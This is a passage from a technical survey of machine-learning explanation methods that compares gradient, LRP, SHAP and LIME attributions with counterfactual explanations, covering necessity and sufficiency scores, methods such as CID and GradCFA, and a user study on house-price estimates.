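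*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes ordinary gradients and a family of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) rules as strategies in a two-player game. In these rules, $\alpha$ weights positive contributions and $\beta$ weights negative ones, and $\alpha - \beta$ must equal 1 to keep the total credit constant. Suppose a unit receives contributions of 3 and $-1$ and outputs 2. Gradient × input gives them credits of 3 and $-1$. LRP gives $(2, 0)$ with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, but $(4, -2)$ with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. Rules from the same family can therefore differ on whether an input counts against the prediction.

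Another choice is how to pass credit through attention. The paper's rule treats the attention weights as fixed and passes credit only through the values they combine. In one test on a vision transformer, this rule had a localisation score of 0.711, compared with 0.624 for ordinary gradients through the attention block. The test used settings selected for good localisation, so the difference may not be typical.

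The same paper gives evidence that similar heat maps do not prove similar computation. It compares trained networks with copies whose weights have been randomised layer by layer. In some cases the attribution maps stayed similar, even though a measure of the paths that credit took through the network clearly separated the trained networks from the randomised copies.

The equality between SmoothGrad and C-LIME does not depend on a network's size, but testing it on individual pixels would take a lot of computation. For the 224 by 224 greyscale images in Cedro and Chlebus's study, C-LIME without a penalty would need at least 50,177 queries to fit one coefficient per pixel and an intercept, and many more for an accurate fit.

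### Telling the causes of disagreement apart

More samples, matched settings and a change of units each remove some disagreements and leave others in place:

| Disagreement | Cause | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad and C-LIME on a smooth network | sampling error | more samples |
| Gradient and SHAP on a linear model | units | multiplying the gradient by the input minus the baseline |
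| Integrated Gradients with black and with average-colour baselines | settings | using the same baseline |
| SmoothGrad and C-LIME on a decision tree | different limits | smoothing the model before taking gradients |
| Integrated Gradients and baseline SHAP on $x_1x_2^2$ | different division of the interaction | nothing, unless one of the methods changes |

For methods that use random samples, repeated runs can separate sampling error from the rest. Let $A$ and $A'$ be explanations from two independent runs of one method, and $B$ and $B'$ from two runs of another, all for the same input. If $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the methods' average explanations at that sample size, then

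$$\|\mu_A - \mu_B\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|A - B\|^2 - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\|A - A'\|^2 - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\|B - B'\|^2.$$

The last two terms measure how much each method's output varies between runs. For the bowl with 15 features and 100 samples, the squared distance between SmoothGrad and C-LIME averages about 6.3. The average is about 1.2 between two runs of SmoothGrad and about 11.4 between two runs of C-LIME. Subtracting half of each from 6.3 leaves about zero, as the theorem requires.

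A result well above zero suggests that the two methods have different settings or different limits. Giving both methods the same baseline and units removes the differences in settings that people most often overlook. One can then repeat the calculation with more samples, because a penalty such as LIME's can shift the average explanation when there are few samples. If a gap remains, the two methods compute different quantities for that model.

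The formula applies to squared distances and has no exact counterpart for lists of top features, but a simpler comparison works for those. If LIME's top five features overlap with those of Integrated Gradients about as much as with those of a second LIME run, the difference between the two methods cannot be distinguished from LIME's own variation between runs, and the user needs more samples before deciding which method to believe.

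## Experiments that compare attributions with counterfactuals

An attribution is a list of numbers and a counterfactual is a new input, so an experiment must put them in a common form to compare them. It can derive importance scores from a set of counterfactuals and compare the resulting feature ranking with the attribution's. It can also test whether a search can reverse the prediction by changing only the features that the attribution ranks highest, or by changing only the others.

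In 2021, Mothilal and colleagues computed LIME and SHAP attributions and searched for counterfactuals for 200 random test inputs from each of three data sets. Adult-Income has eight features from the 1994 US census, and the model predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. LendingClub has eight features of loans from 2007 to 2011, and the model predicts repayment. German-Credit has 20 features, and the model predicts whether a borrower is a good or bad risk.

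They used two generators, Wachter's method with random restarts and DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), and requested between one and eight counterfactuals per input. DiCE searches for several counterfactuals at once, and its objective includes a reward for differences between them.

### Necessity and sufficiency scores

Suppose one requests $m$ counterfactuals for each of $N$ inputs. Let $V_{\text{all}}$ be the number of unique, valid counterfactuals that the search finds when it may change every feature, $V_j$ the number when it may change only feature $j$, and $V_{-j}$ the number when it must leave feature $j$ alone. The two scores are

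$$\text{necessity} = \frac{V_j}{mN}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{V_{\text{all}} - V_{-j}}{mN}.$$

For example, four counterfactuals for each of 10 loan applicants make 40 requests. If the search finds 12 by changing only income, the necessity of income is 12/40 = 0.3. If it finds all 40 with every feature free to change and 36 with income fixed, the sufficiency of income is (40 − 36)/40 = 0.1. Subtracting from $V_{\text{all}}$ keeps searches that fail even with every feature free from raising a feature's sufficiency.

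These scores are cruder than the probabilities they stand in for. In the paper's theory, the necessity of a feature is the share of its alternative values that reverse the prediction, and its sufficiency is the share of settings of the other features that preserve it. Consider again the model that predicts 1 if $0.45x_1 + 0.1x_2 \ge 0.5$, at the input $(1,1)$, with both features spread uniformly between 0 and 1:

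| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity as a probability | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| Sufficiency as a probability | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| Necessity score, if the search never fails | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficiency score, if the search never fails | 0 | 0 |

The probabilities rank $x_1$ first on both criteria. The scores don't distinguish the features, because a good search needs to find only one region where the prediction reverses, and changing either feature alone can reach one. If no feature may move by more than 0.2, only $x_1$ can reverse the prediction, so both scores are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Whether $x_1$ is sufficient therefore depends on the search limit, even though the model and its attributions have not changed.

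A feature's necessity also depends on $m$, the number of counterfactuals requested. A yes-or-no feature has only one alternative value, so changing it alone yields at most one unique counterfactual. Its necessity therefore cannot exceed $1/m$, which is 12.5 per cent when $m = 8$, even if flipping it always reverses the prediction.

### The top features of LIME and SHAP

On German-Credit, none of the three highest-ranked features had a necessity above 50 per cent, and it was often below 30 per cent. When the search could instead change all the features outside the top three, it almost always found a counterfactual. The results on Adult-Income were similar but weaker. Mothilal and colleagues conclude that top features are often unnecessary for the prediction.

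That comparison sets one feature against 17 on German-Credit and against five on Adult-Income. Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that the number of features probably contributes to the German-Credit result. A comparison with one randomly chosen feature would have been fairer. The order within the top three is better evidence about the attributions, and LIME and SHAP did reasonably well on it. Higher-ranked features generally had higher necessity, except for LIME's second feature on Adult-Income, which was usually education.

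The dominant feature in LendingClub is the loan grade, which the company assigns from credit scores and other information. LIME ranked it first for 98 per cent of the inputs and SHAP for 73 per cent. Changing LIME's top feature was almost always enough to produce one counterfactual, but the feature's necessity score fell quickly as the researchers requested more. The grade has seven levels, so changing it alone could produce at most six of eight requested counterfactuals, a necessity of 75 per cent.

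Sufficiency was close to zero on Adult-Income and German-Credit. DiCE still found nearly all the requested counterfactuals with any one of the top three features fixed. Even the loan grade had a sufficiency below 20 per cent with DiCE. Wachter's method gave higher values on LendingClub when the researchers requested several counterfactuals, but only because it had difficulty finding unique ones.

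A score near zero means that changing other features can reverse the prediction. This is true of most models with many features, so no attribution method could have scored much better by picking a different feature. A feature can therefore be the most important without being decisive, and the low scores do not show that LIME or SHAP ranked the features wrongly.

*A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) applies the same necessity and sufficiency scores to models that assess the risk of drilling prospects in oil and gas exploration. It finds that LIME and SHAP sometimes rank features differently than necessity or sufficiency does.

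An explanation can also do well on necessity and poorly on sufficiency, or the reverse. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) tests the features that language models cite when they explain their own answers in words, so these explanations are not attributions. The average rank correlation between the features' necessity and sufficiency was 0.18 to 0.35 for recommending an adviser and 0.38 to 0.87 for monitoring prompts. Each answer cited only three features, so swapping two neighbouring ranks lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5, and the averages are a poor guide to any one answer.

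### Importance scores from counterfactuals

Mothilal and colleagues also scored each feature by the fraction of counterfactuals that change it. For the two-feature model above, they report:

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| SHAP, median input as baseline | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| SHAP, training data as baselines | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Frequency of change, DiCE | 0.975 | 0.967 |
| Frequency of change, Wachter | 1.0 | 0.975 |

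The frequencies are nearly equal because both generators changed both features in almost every counterfactual, although changing either one can be enough. The SHAP values also depend heavily on the baseline. With a baseline of exactly $(0.5, 0.5)$, keeping $x_1$ at 1 gives a score of 0.5, which just meets the threshold, so $x_1$ gets all the credit. A median slightly below 0.5 for $x_2$ would have given SHAP values of $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. The main experiments also used the median baseline, and the paper acknowledges that this may put SHAP at a disadvantage.

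On LendingClub, where the loan grade dominates, the counterfactual frequencies correlated well with LIME and SHAP. On German-Credit, the correlation between DiCE's frequencies and either attribution method stayed below 0.25 and could turn negative as the number of counterfactuals grew. The features that LIME ranked 13th and 18th on average were DiCE's top two for 98 per cent of the inputs.

Much of this gap comes from the method used to generate the counterfactuals. On German-Credit, the frequencies from Wachter's method agreed better with LIME and SHAP than with the frequencies from DiCE. DiCE rewards diversity, which leads it to change different features across counterfactuals, including minor ones. A feature can therefore score highly because it provides another way to change the prediction, rather than because it has a large effect.

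The correlations also compare averages over 200 inputs, which can hide disagreement on individual inputs. For most features, the methods' rankings on individual inputs differed significantly, even for LIME and SHAP on Adult-Income, where their averages agreed closely.

The largest test in the paper used a neural network that predicts whether an emergency patient will be admitted to hospital. The network uses 222 features: 13 from triage, 9 demographic ones and 200 yes-or-no features for the patient's complaints. LIME and SHAP had almost no correlation here. DiCE's frequencies ranked demographic features much higher than LIME did, so an auditor who relied on LIME alone could miss that changing a patient's demographic data can alter the prediction.

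Changing LIME's third-ranked feature also produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second. For about a quarter of patients, that third feature was a severity index assigned by a nurse. The index has several levels while a complaint has only two values, so the cap on unique counterfactuals may account for part of the difference. DiCE's search was also less reliable on this data set. When asked for eight counterfactuals, it found all eight for only 53 of the 200 patients.

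### Changing one condition at a time

LIME and DiCE differ in their perturbations, baseline, units and generator, so any of these could explain a disagreement between them. Albini and colleagues removed most of this ambiguity by giving SHAP and the frequency score the same counterfactuals and relaxing the conditions of their equivalence theorem separately.

Requiring sparse counterfactuals had the largest effect on the rankings, partly because of how the counterfactuals were chosen. They were the nearest training examples with the opposite prediction, with distance measured by percentile, so a move from the 40th to the 55th percentile of income counts as a distance of 0.15. Each example is a different person, who will usually differ at least slightly in most continuous features. Nearly all those features then count as changed, whether or not the model uses them.

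To get sparse counterfactuals, Albini and colleagues searched for subsets of the changes in which every change was needed to change the prediction, and kept the subset that required the smallest overall change to the input.

They then tested the explanations in four ways. Two tests measured versions of necessity and sufficiency for the top $k$ features together. For the other two, they moved the top features in the direction the counterfactuals suggested until the decision changed, then measured how far the input had moved and how closely it resembled real data. The SHAP variants performed about equally well on all four tests, except in realism on their Lending Club data, where sparse counterfactuals can be less plausible. The frequency scores varied much more, depending on whether the counterfactuals were sparse.

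This design makes it possible to trace a difference in rankings to a particular condition, which the 2021 comparison did not. The results don't show how SHAP with an ordinary baseline would compare with counterfactuals from a different generator, because every frequency score came from the same nearest neighbours.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025), in *CID*, use failed counterfactuals as well as successful ones. They generate 50 inputs that reverse the prediction and 50 that do not, then estimate each feature's distribution in the two groups, $p$ and $q$. The feature's importance is

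$$1 - \frac{\int \min(p, q)}{\int \max(p, q)}.$$

If a feature is distributed uniformly from 0 to 2 among the successes and from 1 to 3 among the failures, its score is $1 - 0.5/1.5 = \tfrac23$. A feature scores zero if a generator changes it equally often and to the same values in both groups, which corrects a weakness of the frequency score. But the method scores each feature separately. If a prediction reverses when exactly one of two switches is on, each switch can be on in half the successes and half the failures, so both score zero even though together they determine the outcome.

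Conti and colleagues tested the method on diabetes and heart-disease data and report that it did better than existing methods on two measures of faithfulness to the model. They also repeated the calculation 100 times for one input from each data set, and the method's scores varied more than DiCE's.

### GradCFA

Sanderson, Mao and Woo (2025), in *GradCFA*, compute an attribution during the search for counterfactuals. Their algorithm minimises

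$$L = L_{\text{val}} + \tfrac12\bigl(L_{\text{prox}} + L_{\text{spars}} + L_{\text{plaus}} + 1 - L_{\text{div}}\bigr) + L_{\text{cat}}$$

by gradient descent. The terms measure whether the model gives the desired prediction, how far the features move, how many of them change, how far the result lies from real data and how much the counterfactuals differ from one another. The last term keeps categorical features valid. If the total stays too high, the algorithm adds random noise to the changed features and tries again.

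As written, the sparsity term counts the features that change by more than a threshold. This count is a step function, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and it cannot guide gradient descent. It can still affect the result through the restarts, which depend on the value of the loss.

The attribution is the size of the average gradient over the $T$ steps of the search:

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = \left\|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial f(c_t)}{\partial c_{t,i}}\right\|,$$

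where $c_t$ is the candidate counterfactual at step $t$. This resembles Integrated Gradients, but the path starts from random values instead of the input, and the method never multiplies by the distance travelled. The attributions are therefore unsigned slopes and do not satisfy completeness. If the search spends most of its steps near its final point, they approximate the gradient at the counterfactual, which for the nearest Euclidean counterfactual is parallel to the change itself. Gradients of opposite sign along the way can also cancel, so a feature that matters at every step may score zero.

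Sanderson and colleagues compared the counterfactuals with those of three other methods, including CARE, which uses a genetic algorithm. They trained a small neural network on part of a data set of 690 credit applications and averaged the results over the test set, a fifth of the data.

| | GradCFA | Wachter | DiCE | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance moved (lower is better) | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
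| Share of features changed (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Distance from real data (lower is better) | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Diversity (higher is better) | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Probability of desired class (higher is better) | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Average, with the first three reversed | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The average favours GradCFA because it is calculated from scores for the five qualities that GradCFA optimises, and because Sanderson and colleagues tuned GradCFA's settings on the test set. Wachter's method would still be the best choice for an applicant who wants the smallest change.

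The paper has less evidence on attributions. It compares GradCFA with SHAP on only one example from each of three data sets, two of which cover obesity and fetal health. The top feature matched each time, but the lower ranks varied.

A second test fixed one feature at a time and repeated the search. Fixing prior default lowered the average probability of approval from 0.78 to 0.37, so the search failed. Fixing debt, which had the lowest attribution, left it at 0.77. On the obesity data, fixing weight lowered the probability of the desired class to 0.18. This is effectively a sufficiency test, though the paper does not call it one. The results support using the attributions to identify which features GradCFA itself needs. They do not show that the attributions describe the model better than SHAP does, because the paper reports no matching test of SHAP's rankings.

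The paper's example counterfactuals also show that a frequency score could disagree with these attributions. For one credit applicant, prior default and debt both change in all five counterfactuals, so their frequencies are equal, but the attributions rank one first and the other last. Some of the counterfactuals are also unusable as recourse. Those for an overweight person reduce height as well as weight, although a user can forbid changes to features such as height.

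### Experiments with people

None of these measures shows whether an explanation helps anyone. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 count which found that only 7 per cent of papers proposing counterfactual methods include any test with users. Some earlier user studies found that counterfactuals improved people's performance, while others found no improvement.

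Röber and colleagues asked 236 people to estimate house prices with help from an AI model. They randomly assigned each person to receive no explanation, feature importance scores, a single counterfactual or an interval counterfactual. An interval counterfactual gives a range for each feature instead of one value. For example, the explanation might be that a floor area between 120 and 140 square metres would have raised the predicted price above a threshold.

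In the first part, participants saw the house's features, the model's prediction and their group's explanation, then estimated the true price. Only the interval group had significantly smaller errors than the group without explanations. The other two groups' errors were also smaller on average, but chance could explain the differences ($p = 0.08$ for single counterfactuals and $p = 0.16$ for importance scores).

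According to the paper's discussion, the three types of explanation did not differ significantly, which contradicts the abstract's claim that intervals were clearly superior to the others. One explanation can significantly outperform the control group while another narrowly fails to, even when there is no real difference between the two.

In the second part, participants saw new houses without predictions or explanations and guessed the true price and the model's prediction. The four groups did equally well. There is no sign that people learned how the model worked, whatever help the intervals gave in the first part.

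In the third part, participants chose between their own estimate and the model's. The interval group chose the model more often than the control group, but this difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features. Röber and colleagues treat relying on the model as a measure of trust. Relying on it was usually sensible here, because participants tended to make larger errors on their own. The experiment does not show whether intervals would help people notice when a model is wrong.

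Participants in the experiment were not asked which change would alter a prediction, which a counterfactual shows directly, or how much each feature had contributed, which an attribution is meant to measure. Asking every group both questions could show whether counterfactuals help most with the first and attributions with the second.
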